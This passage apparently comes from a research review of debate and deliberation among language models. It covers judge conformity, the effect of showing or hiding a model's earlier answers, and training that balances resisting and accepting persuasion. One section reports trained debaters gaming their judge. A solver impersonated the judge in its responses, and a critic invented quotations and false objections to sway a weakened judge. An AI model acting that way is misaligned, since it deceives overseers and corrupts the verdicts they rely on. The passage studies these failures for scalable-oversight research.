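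In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the instructions required a consensus, the rate rose to 53.8% for the minority and fell to 5.1% for the majority. Peer debates show the same kind of conformity. Conforming could not raise average accuracy in these panels, because the design made the majority's belief false half of the time.

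In panels of identical judges, the minority yielded more often when it was right than when it was wrong, the opposite of what we would expect if the judges had been following the better argument.

| Panel | Minority judges with a true belief who gave up the right answer | Minority judges with a false belief who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
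| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The researchers suggest that false positions may be more persuasive when neither side has an advantage. They tested this in three-copy panels, but the evidence is thin because, after correction for multiple tests, the gap could be due to chance. The reversal in varied panels is well supported only for panels of seven, where deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

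Variety may not have caused that improvement. The varied panels mixed five models and also gave the judges different demographic descriptions, so either change could have mattered. They also included models that had judged the debates better than Claude Sonnet 4 when each judged alone, so a panel of seven copies of GPT-5.2 might have improved too.

Requiring panels of three model copies to reach consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Nearly all of the loss occurred in panels where most copies held the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. The scoring may exaggerate the harm, because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. These made up 4.1% of all panels, so they could account for most of the five-point fall. If so, the requirement lowered accuracy more by preventing verdicts than by producing unanimous wrong ones.

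Voting without discussion did not cause this damage. Majority votes in panels of three copies rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, and votes weighted by each judge's confidence rose from 52.5% to 55.3%, though neither gain was significant. Expanding the panels to seven judges did not reliably help.

Voting worked better with people. The researchers sorted 216 participants who had seen the debates into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The researchers formed the groups afterwards, so the members had not voted together.

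If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority vote is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is 0.648 for *p* = 0.6 and 0.352 for *p* = 0.4. Voting therefore raises accuracy when each judge is right more than half the time and lowers it when each is right less than half the time. For people, the main benefit came from the debate, which raised their accuracy from below one half to above it. Copies of one model with the same false belief gain little from voting, because their errors are not independent.

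In another condition, people read the debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading. After the discussion, it was 62.2%, but their average confidence had risen by another five points.

### Why the studies disagree

Rahman and colleagues also tested model judges with assigned beliefs, and theirs did better than people. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew this information and 77.3% when they did not. People were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without this information was right 69.8% of the time. In the technology debates, GPT-4o with assigned beliefs ended at only 60.9%, averaged over true and false beliefs.

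Since the judge was the same model, the difference must come from the tasks and the instructions. The statements about technology almost followed from the assigned beliefs. A judge who has to hold that no reliable supersonic aircraft exists can hardly accept that a ban constrained a market for them. The COVID-19 claims were less closely tied to general beliefs. For example, both a supporter and an opponent of masks could accept the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Sceptical people had judged 62.0% of the claims correctly before any debate, almost as many as people with mainstream beliefs.

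The better score therefore doesn't show that models resist false beliefs more successfully than people do. GPT-4o may also have learned the answers to some claims in training. It is less clear why the descriptions helped at all.

A second difference is how much new information the debate provides. The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments had not read the story and depended on the debaters' quotations. Carro and colleagues (2026) suggest that debate helps most in such cases, and less when a judge has to revise a belief. Their human judges probably knew little about the technologies, while most of the facts were probably in the models' training data.

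Judges also differ in how they use what they read. Elasky and colleagues gave weak judges programming problems and visual logic puzzles, each with a stronger model's answer. The judge could see everything it needed, so a critic could help only by pointing out something the judge had missed. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and had no effect in the other two.

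In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked less when a critic joined. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 16–31% in debate, where it tended to summarise what the two sides had written.

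The two conditions succeeded or failed together, so five pairings can't show which matters more. But the drop in checking suggests that debate can fail when the judge treats the exchange as a substitute for checking the answer, even though a second speaker gives the judge a reason to check it.

In the successful pairings, debate helped mostly by making judges less likely to endorse wrong answers. It cut these endorsements by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often judges rejected right answers. This is the most useful correction for training, where endorsing a wrong answer would reward a mistake.

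### When training targets the judge

None of the debaters above had trained against the judges they faced. Such training can teach a debater what persuades a particular judge. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2026), the solver and the critic were copies of one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and they trained against a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts it won, and the critic's was the remaining share.

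Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge or an opponent in its responses. It did so in about 90% of responses when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the solver did not learn to do this. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the true answers.

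Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, because the reward favoured objections. An objection from a critic trained this way is therefore weak evidence of a mistake until the judge has checked it.

The danger was greater when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then easily swayed the judge by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critic kept the judge accurate for longer and brought the solver's accuracy nearly back to the level it reached with the normal judge.

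Elasky and colleagues, however, found that rebuttals added almost nothing to the critic's first statement. The critics' incentives may explain the difference. An untrained critic that can agree with a solution has little reason to bluff, so there is little for a rebuttal to expose. If the critic has been trained to bluff, the solver has false claims to refute, and a weak judge may need to read the refutation.

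A judge can also be too hard to persuade. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly. When the researchers instead trained it to classify solutions itself, it learned to do so accurately, so it could spot errors. They suspect that the critic improved slowly because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy.

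Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics in a similar way, with less encouraging results. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. They think the problems were too easy for the starting model, which led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, so this explanation remains untested.

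For judges who can be swayed, both experiments suggest that flip rates measured with untrained debaters may be too optimistic. A judge's tendency to favour long critiques or the first argument causes occasional errors in an ordinary debate, but a debater can learn in training to exploit it every time. The word limits in the study by Kenton and colleagues stopped debaters from exploiting the preference for long critiques, but also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors in full. Taking eight verdicts from the same judge did not solve the problem, because repetition averages out random errors but not a consistent bias.

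## What changes when a model cannot see its own earlier answers?

A model answering in the second round of a debate has no memory of the first, so it can knowingly keep its earlier answer only if the prompt contains it. Including that answer can matter more than the debate itself. In one set of simulated debates, adding one line that restated each model's position prevented most changes of side, while hiding everything the other participants wrote made little difference.

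### What a model has in round two

The experimenter chooses what to put in each new prompt, and published experiments differ widely.

| Design | What the model can learn about its own earlier answers |
|---|---|
| Full transcript, own turns marked | What it answered in every round, and why |
| Last round only | Its latest answer, but not whether it had changed before |
| Unmarked transcript | Everyone's answers, but not which were its own |
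| Peers' answers only | Nothing |
| Separate record of beliefs | A summary that software keeps outside the model |

Experimenters can combine these designs. In Pokharel and Dantu's diagnosis experiment, each copy saw its own last answer and one neighbour's, but nothing older.

Suppose a model and two peers are asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. The model says Madrid, and both peers say Rome. The next prompt could present that round in either of these ways.

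| Part of the prompt | Own answer marked | Own answer unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands? | The same |
| Last round | You answered Madrid. Agent 2 answered Rome. Agent 3 answered Rome. | The answers in the last round were Rome, Madrid and Rome. |
| Request | Give your answer for this round. | The same |

Both prompts contain the same three answers, but only in the first can the model see that choosing Rome would mean changing its mind. If the prompt contained only the peers' answers, every answer shown would be Rome. Hiding a model's answer therefore removes both the knowledge that the answer was its own and one vote for that answer.

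A reasoning model may also have produced long hidden reasoning before its first answer. If the protocol resends only the visible answer, the model sees its conclusion without the reasoning behind it. Whether the prompt includes the earlier reasoning depends on the interface and its settings, so experimenters have to check this for each model. None of the experiments below compares results with and without the earlier reasoning.

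### Hiding the answer from a model under pressure

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested four open-weight models on facts that take two steps to recall. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, for example, a model has to get from the church to Spain, and from Spain to Madrid. They call the middle step, here Spain, the bridge, and nobody in the conversation names it.

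Each model first answered alone. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. The researchers kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, so every switch to the peers' answer was a harmful flip. In the main experiment, the model's first answer stayed in the prompt. In a second version, the words "(answer submitted)" replaced it. In a third, the model had not answered before it read its peers' answers.

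| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Gave in, no earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Three of the models were firmer when they could see their own answer, and the effect on Qwen3.5-4B was very large. Llama was less firm when it could see its answer. Ni and Zou ran Llama in a chat format, with the peers' statements inside a user's message, while all the other models continued a plain transcript. Llama may have treated the peers' claims as coming from a user, so the difference may be due to the format as much as the model.

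The plain transcript may also have exaggerated the effect for Qwen3.5-4B. Language models tend to continue patterns in text, so when an earlier line shows Agent 1 completing the statement with Madrid, the model can easily repeat that line. Without it, the only pattern left is three identical sentences that end in Rome. The experiment can't separate this kind of copying from a tendency to maintain an earlier answer.

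*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested how seeing its own earlier answer affects a model, both with and without opposition. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The next prompt either showed Gemma its choice or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also included a choice and an accuracy rating attributed to another model, which did not exist. In some trials that model's choice was also "xx", so Gemma received no new information.

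Across all conditions, Gemma changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see them and 32.5% when it couldn't. When an adviser disagreed, it changed 39.2% of the answers it could see and 85.0% of those it couldn't. When it could see its answer and received no advice, it never changed it. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

Kumaran and colleagues then checked whether Gemma was simply copying the answer it was shown. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it always answered correctly, and in some trials showed it the wrong answer as if it were its own. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when the prompt showed its real, correct answer. So Gemma did process the question again, but it still kept a plainly wrong answer in about a quarter of those trials, averaged over all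 kinds of advice.

Some models reverse their decisions even when they can see their earlier answers. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, put models' earlier outputs back into the prompt in Korean-language decision problems. The newer models reversed their decisions 38.5% of the time on average, and rates for individual models ranged from 1% to 85%.

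### How much a model should yield

The latitude experiment also offers a standard for judging whether a model yielded too much. Let *c* be the model's confidence in its first answer and *r* the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, Bayes' rule gives the first answer a new probability of

c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the probability that the model's answer is correct falls to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63, so the model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

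Gemma switched far too easily when it could not see its earlier answer. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice is no better than chance, but Gemma still followed it more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. For an adviser with 60% accuracy, the threshold was 92%. On average, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence about two and a half times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice raised it by about the right amount.

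Seeing its own answer introduced the opposite error, overconfidence. With no advice, Gemma's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when its answer was hidden and 21 points too high when the answer was visible. When an adviser disagreed, this overconfidence and Gemma's overreaction to the disagreement partly cancelled. Its final confidence in its first answer was 30 points too low with the answer hidden and about 9 points too high with it visible, so showing Gemma its answer brought it closer to the ideal response even though the answer contained no new evidence.

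### Reading a premise that nobody stated

A model that gives in may still have worked out the premise behind the right answer. Ni and Zou looked for this premise, the bridge, in the residual stream, the internal state that each layer of the network reads and adds to. They took this state as the model began its second answer and converted it into a ranking of every word-piece in the vocabulary.

A simple way to do this is the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as if it were the last one. Ni and Zou relied mainly on the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the state by a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. They then measured how often the bridge ranked in the top 100 and subtracted the rate for a control word from an unrelated fact.

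| Models that gave in | Bridge score, own answer visible | Bridge score, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.25 |

A score of 0 means the bridge appeared no more often than the control word. The logit lens rarely placed the bridge in the top 100 at these layers when the answer was visible, with scores of 0.06 or less. The hidden condition matters most because the model could not have recovered the bridge from its earlier answer, so it must have computed the bridge from the question while giving its peers' answer.

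This resembles public compliance without private acceptance, but a model can represent a premise without believing it. In three of the models, agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind the wrong answer. That effect came from questions about people and universities, where the peers' answer fits many possible bridges, so it may reflect only a loose association. A score near zero also doesn't show that a model has revised its view. When a coordinator told the models what to state regardless of what they believed, the score for the original bridge fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero in the other three, even though the order gave them no reason to revise their views.

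To test whether the premise still affected the answer, Ni and Zou pushed each model's internal state towards the original bridge. At the most effective strength, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of attempts with Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they pushed towards an unrelated bridge. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and their margins of error touch. The push had hardly any effect on Gemma and Llama, although Gemma's bridge had been about as readable as Qwen3.6-27B's.

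The results also depend on the cutoff. If only the top 10 words count, the score with the answer visible falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others. The test is possible only for facts a model already knows, which were 3–9% of the collection. The hidden premises also did not help groups reach better answers. When copies of each model debated freely, a vote based on their internal states was no more accurate in the first round than a vote based on what they wrote.

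### Debates that end the same way without an opponent

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change sides because of one another's arguments. The researchers gave six models the profiles of Korean citizens and switched off reasoning. Each agent chose between two positions on a policy question in a private survey. The agents then debated in groups of six, three on each side, for three rounds with the full transcript in view. The researchers repeated the survey after every round.

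The agents never saw their survey answers, so an agent could choose a side in the survey and then argue against it in its first speech, and nothing in its prompt would show the contradiction.

Jang and colleagues ran two controls. In the sealed monologue, each agent spoke three times but saw only its own earlier speeches. In the other, agents answered the survey again without speaking. The table shows the average number of agents, out of six, that supported the first position at the end when GPT-6 Sol played all of them. Every group started with three supporters of that position.

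| First position | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Put the environment before economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Protect the environment through penalties, not voluntary effort | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Adapt to climate change before expanding renewable energy | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Develop renewable energy before recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Expand childcare before improving the school curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
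| Support families with tax benefits, not cash | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Help families with housing by easing income limits on loans | 5.70 | 5.55 |

The same agents ended in nearly the same place in debates as in monologues, where they could read nobody else. Across the six models, 41–50% of agents changed sides in debates and 39–44% in monologues. For every model except Qwen3.8-flash, the average difference in the final count between the two formats was reliably less than half an agent. The debates still looked persuasive because an evenly divided group almost always reached a clear majority and the speeches increasingly responded to earlier points.

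When GPT-6 Sol answered the survey again without speaking, it changed only 16% of its answers (5–30% across the six models), and the groups stayed close to an even split. Most of the movement therefore seems to come from making speeches, whether or not anyone else speaks.

The way the researchers formed the groups suggests why. In the first survey, 90% of GPT-6 Sol's agents put the environment before growth, so an evenly split group had to draw half its members from the other 10%. An agent from that minority may give the model's usual view when it cannot see its survey answer. Consistent with this explanation, groups finished close together on six of the seven questions, whether they had started unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other or evenly split.

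Other participants had some effect. The results of individual groups differed more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue. For GPT-6 Sol, the extra difference was about a third of an agent. It was largest on the question about penalties, the only one on which its agents had disagreed in the survey.

### One line of restatement

Jang and colleagues then added one line to each agent's first debate prompt, saying which side the agent supported. They did not repeat the line in later rounds.

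| Model | Changed sides, nothing restated | Changed sides, position restated | Position restated, own speeches hidden from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 49% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 1% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 44% | 9% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 46% | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 44% | 5% | 32% |

The last two columns come from the same debates. For the last column, the researchers removed an agent's own speeches only from the prompt for the private survey. This restored most or all of the movement in five models and less of it in GPT-6 Sol. But in a separate run on three questions, in which agents opened by arguing for their side, hiding GPT-6 Sol's own speeches raised its rate from 0% to 47%. Hiding the speeches of a peer on the same side left the rate at 0%, so the loss of one supporting voice can't explain the change.

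The restated line therefore seems to work by leading the agent to argue for the side it states in the first round. The agent's later answers then follow the speeches it can see. This also explains how agents could change sides in sealed monologues even though they saw their own speeches. Those speeches often argued for a different side from the one the agent had chosen in the survey.

The restated line also helped agents keep sides they had not chosen. The researchers assigned sides to match public opinion, regardless of the agents' own survey answers. With the line, between 1% and 27% of these agents changed sides, depending on the model, compared with about half without it. This makes the effect hard to describe as conviction.

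The transcripts did not show that the agents had stopped changing sides. Two other models graded the debates and gave groups in which no agent changed sides 1.95 out of 2 for respect, compared with 1.25 for ordinary groups. Agents in the unchanging groups also responded to one another's points slightly more often. A reader would probably think their debates were more thoughtful than the ordinary ones.

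### Replaying a real deliberation

In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume or halt the construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the recorded age, sex, province, occupation and party of people who had answered the first survey. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and debated in groups of six. The table shows the share who favoured resuming construction among those who chose a side.

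| | First survey | After information | After debate | After monologue | After debate with position restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% | 43.2% |
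| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% | 52.8% |

The panel's overall view barely changed during its final three-day session, while the agents' views moved by as much as 18 points. After the ordinary debate, every model had a majority in favor of halting construction, the opposite of the panel's recommendation. The monologues again led to final views close to those from the debates.

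The last column is closer to the panel simply because the restated line gave each agent the real respondent's answer from the first survey, even if the agent would have chosen the other side. When the two answers differed, 88–100% of agents ended on the side they had been given. Supplying people's answers did not make the agents deliberate more like people.

The replay is a demanding test because the agents lacked the expert presentations and questions from the real session. Individual panelists may also have switched in opposite directions, leaving the panel's total steady. All six models could correctly state what the panel had recommended, and changing the reactors' names did not bring any model more than two points closer to the panel, so knowledge of the outcome does not explain the mismatch.

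Jang and colleagues also used these agents to test directly how much the stated source of an argument matters. Each agent received one argument against its current side, and only the argument's source label varied.

| Label on the argument | GPT-6 Sol switched sides | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own last turn | 92.6% | 80.7–92.6% |
| No source | 74.5% | 36.1–91.0% |
| An expert on the issue | 33.5% | 14.7–76.3% |
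| Another participant | 18.1% | 9.8–57.0% |

The agents had not written these arguments, but a label saying they had reversed most of their answers. This test separates the effect of ownership from that of content, which hiding an answer cannot do. However, it may not measure persuasion, because the survey asks which side the agent is closer to, and an agent that has apparently just argued for halting construction would most naturally report that side. Labeling an argument as another participant's also had a large effect. In every model, the argument was less effective with that label than with no source, which is a problem for debate.

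### Making agents stateless on purpose

Some researchers want to remove the influence of a model's own history. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, studied whether models hold their positions differently when a prompt gives them a race, age or gender. Two copies of a model discussed questions from fairness benchmarks, one with an assigned identity and one without. In each round they saw only the previous round's answers, with no indication of which copy had written each one.

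Tang and colleagues give three reasons for this design. First, models tend to anchor on their own outputs, and an unmarked transcript keeps that tendency from being mistaken for an effect of identity. Second, any earlier turn in a full conversation could have caused a change, which makes the effect of one label hard to isolate. Third, the number of possible full histories grows quickly, since varying one yes-or-no feature in each round produces 2 histories after one round and 1,024 after ten.

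The study measures the shift rate, which is the probability that an agent adopts its peer's last answer when the two disagree. Across eight open-weight models and about 8 million transcripts, ten combinations of model and identity gave a significant result on all three benchmarks when the prompt presented the agent as a person. In all ten, having an identity made the agent switch less often. Most of the ten involved agents described as Black or older, and most came from the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 models.

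The design suits this purpose because the researchers compare conditions that differ only in the label. But the agent can't tell which of the two answers it reads was its own, and it counts as persistent if it picks the same one as before. "Position persistence", the researchers' name for a low shift rate, is therefore closer to a measure of how reliably a model reaches the same conclusion twice than of how stubbornly it holds a position. The rate may not predict how the model would behave in a debate that marks its turns, and Tang and colleagues leave longer histories to later work.

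### Keeping the position outside the model

A protocol can also store a position as a number instead of leaving the model to infer it from a transcript. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, describe software that does this. One model extracts the arguments from each message, and a scoring step rates their strength from 0 to 1. If two arguments on the same side are nearly identical, only the stronger one counts, so an opponent gains nothing by repeating itself. The software then computes

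L = Σ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ)

Here pᵢ is +1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, and sᵢ is the argument's strength. The weight γᵢ equals *a* (anchoring) for arguments the agent started with and *u* (uptake) for those it receives later. A final step converts L into a stance between −1 and 1. The debating model receives this stance and the stored arguments, and bases its reply on them.

Suppose an agent starts with two supporting arguments of strength 0.8 and *a* = 1, which gives it a stance of 0.53. It then receives three opposing arguments of strength 0.6. Its stance falls to 0.40 with an uptake of 0.2, and to −0.12 with an uptake of 1, which means it changes sides. Whether the same arguments change the agent's side therefore depends on the uptake, which the experimenter sets.

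The models closely followed the stances the software supplied. An outside model's ratings of the stances in their replies had a correlation of 0.96 with the supplied ones. A reader can trace every change to particular arguments, which no transcript allows. But the firmness comes from *a* and *u*, so it does not show how firm the model would be by itself. The formula also only partly reproduced human changes of opinion. When replayed on the discussions that Chuang and colleagues recorded, it worked best for people who moved in the direction of the evidence they had received, but many people did not move or moved for other reasons.

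### Why Shao's reminders did not help

Restating a position nearly eliminated changes in position in the policy debates, but Shao found that reminding agents of their starting answers at every turn did not reduce consensus on the Wason card task.

Jang and colleagues compared a prompt that contained the agent's position with one that didn't, whereas Shao's agents always had their starting answer and the reminder only repeated it. Both results make sense if the first mention has most of the effect, as Chuang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o mini also suggested. But this can't be the full explanation, because having the answer in the prompt did not prevent agreement in Shao's groups. They reached consensus nearly every time when agents had only their starting answer.

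The wording explains more of the difference. Jang and colleagues tell an agent that it supports a side, which the agent could easily read as a role to play. Shao's closest equivalent, an instruction to reason from the starting answer and defend it, did reduce consensus, especially in chat mode. Adding the reminder to this instruction did not reduce consensus further. Models seem to become firmer when they are told to hold a position than when they are told what their position was.

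The kind of question probably matters as well. A model that works out the answer to the card task has a reason to discard an assigned wrong answer, and most changes in Shao's reasoning mode were towards the correct cards. The policy questions have no answer that a model can work out. Kumaran and colleagues found both patterns in a single model, Gemma. It usually kept a visible answer about a city's latitude, which it could not check, but usually rejected a planted answer about which number was even.

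Reasoning was off in the policy debates and on in one of Shao's two modes, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because most of Shao's agents also abandoned their answers in chat mode, where reasoning was off. Shao's small study of hiring ethics is harder to explain. The question had no right answer, yet agents changed their positions more when reminded of their earlier answers, though this may be due to chance. A better test would give the same models questions with and without right answers, and compare the effect of a neutral note of their earlier answer with that of a line stating which side they support.

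### Conviction or consistency

A model may stick to an answer because it would reach the same conclusion again from the question and the evidence, or because it agrees with whatever earlier answer appears in the prompt. These look the same while the model can see its real earlier answers. An experimenter can tell them apart by hiding those answers or replacing them with false ones.

Most of the evidence from these tests suggests that models hold positions to stay consistent with earlier ones. Most of the models changed their positions far more often when they couldn't see their own earlier answers or speeches. Agents defended sides they had not chosen and adopted arguments they had not written. Gemma became more confident when it saw its own answer, although the answer contained nothing it couldn't compute again from the question.

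The main evidence on the other side is the even-number test, which shows that a model that can easily check an answer does not keep it just because it is attributed to the model. Relying on a record can also be sensible. A person who spent an hour on a calculation has good reason to trust the result in their notes, and the same could be true of a reasoning model that spent thousands of tokens on its first answer but no longer has that reasoning in its prompt. These experiments mostly used short answers or models with reasoning switched off, so they don't show how much weight such a record deserves.

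A debater with an assigned side only needs to be consistent, because its job is to keep making the same case. Consistency is a weakness in a judge or a peer, since either may keep an early mistake because the transcript attributes it to them. Anyone who can edit the transcript can also choose which position the judge or peer will defend.

### Comparisons with people who remember

Researchers cannot run the hidden-answer condition on people, because people usually remember what they said a minute ago. A model has only what the experimenter puts in the prompt, so its earlier answers can be hidden from it. Asch's students gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of trials. Qwen3.5-4B did so on 8% of questions when its own answer was visible and 89% when it was hidden, so the same model could look much less or much more conformist than people, depending on the condition.

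The closest human comparison for each condition depends on when participants committed to an answer. Asch's students heard the majority before answering, as in the condition with no earlier answer, where Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 62% of questions. Some of Deutsch and Gerard's participants wrote down their judgement first. They erred on 6% to 10% of trials on average, compared with about 25% for participants in the anonymous setting who wrote nothing. Qwen3.5-4B's rate also fell, from 62% to 8%, when it could see its earlier answer, but the tasks are too different to compare the sizes of the effects, and the causes may differ. Deutsch and Gerard's participants became more independent even when they knew they would throw the sheet away, so they did not need to keep the record. In the hidden condition, Qwen3.5-4B had also answered before seeing its peers' answers, but without the text of its own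 answer it gave in more often than if it had never answered.

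## Can models be made firm without being closed to correction?

Restating a model's position makes the model hold it more firmly, whether it is right or wrong. A judge or peer needs to hold firm only when it is right. Training on both misleading and corrective dialogues has come closest to achieving this. In small models, it has greatly improved resistance to false arguments while preserving most of their willingness to accept true ones. Most tests of such methods used scripted messages or cooperative peers, so it is unclear how well the methods would work against a debater that gains from misleading the model.

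### Two numbers to improve together

A useful test has to measure both resistance (the share of right answers a model keeps after hearing a false argument) and acceptance (the share of wrong answers it corrects after hearing a true one). Suppose four models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Someone then argues against every answer, using false arguments against the right ones and true arguments against the wrong ones.

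| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 60 of 60 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 60 |
| Always gives way | 0 of 60 (0%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40 |
| Gives way half the time, at random | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 50 |
| Usually gives way to true arguments only | 54 of 60 (90%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 84 |

The model that never changes its answer resists every false argument, but it also rejects all 40 true ones. In the first three rows, resistance and acceptance add up to 100%, because a model that ignores whether an argument is sound can only raise one by lowering the other. Subtracting the share of right answers lost from the share of wrong answers corrected gives a measure of selectivity, which is zero for these three models and 65 points for the last. This measure is rough because models may also give up wrong answers simply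 because they are less sure of them.

GPT-4o's results in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* show why it matters to measure both resistance to misleading appeals and acceptance of corrections. After three misleading appeals, GPT-4o gave up only 12.5% of its right answers to safety questions, but it also accepted only 26.3% of corrections. On MMLU-Pro, it gave up about half of its right answers and accepted 85.3% of corrections. It was firmer on the safety questions but less selective, because the gap between the two rates was 14 points there and 34 points on MMLU-Pro.

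### Training on both kinds of dialogue

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced persuasion-balanced training. The researchers took their training examples from conversations about trivia questions between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. At each turn, they generated several replies by giving the speaker different instructions, such as to argue from logic or to resist the other side, so each conversation branched. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it.

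One question was who is the only singer to have recorded three James Bond themes. A model that had correctly named Shirley Bassey scored higher for keeping that answer than for agreeing when its partner suggested Paul McCartney. A model that had started with McCartney scored higher for agreeing when its partner suggested Bassey. The researchers paired replies to the same conversation that had different scores. They then dropped some of the examples of resisting, which were more common, to balance them with the examples of agreeing.

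They used these pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply over another. For a conversation x with a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂, the training minimises

L = −log σ(β log[p(y₁|x) / p₀(y₁|x)] − β log[p(y₂|x) / p₀(y₂|x)])

Here p is the probability that the model currently gives a reply, p₀ is the probability that a fixed reference copy gives it, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. L falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The preferred reply resists persuasion in some pairs and accepts it in others, so a model can't do well on all of them by always disagreeing.

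The researchers tested the models on new conversations, half of which called for resistance and half for acceptance.

| Model and training | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| Trained only to accept | 27.6% | 57.4% |
| Trained only to resist | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Trained on both | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 54.5% | 61.5% |
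| Trained only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Trained only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Trained on both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

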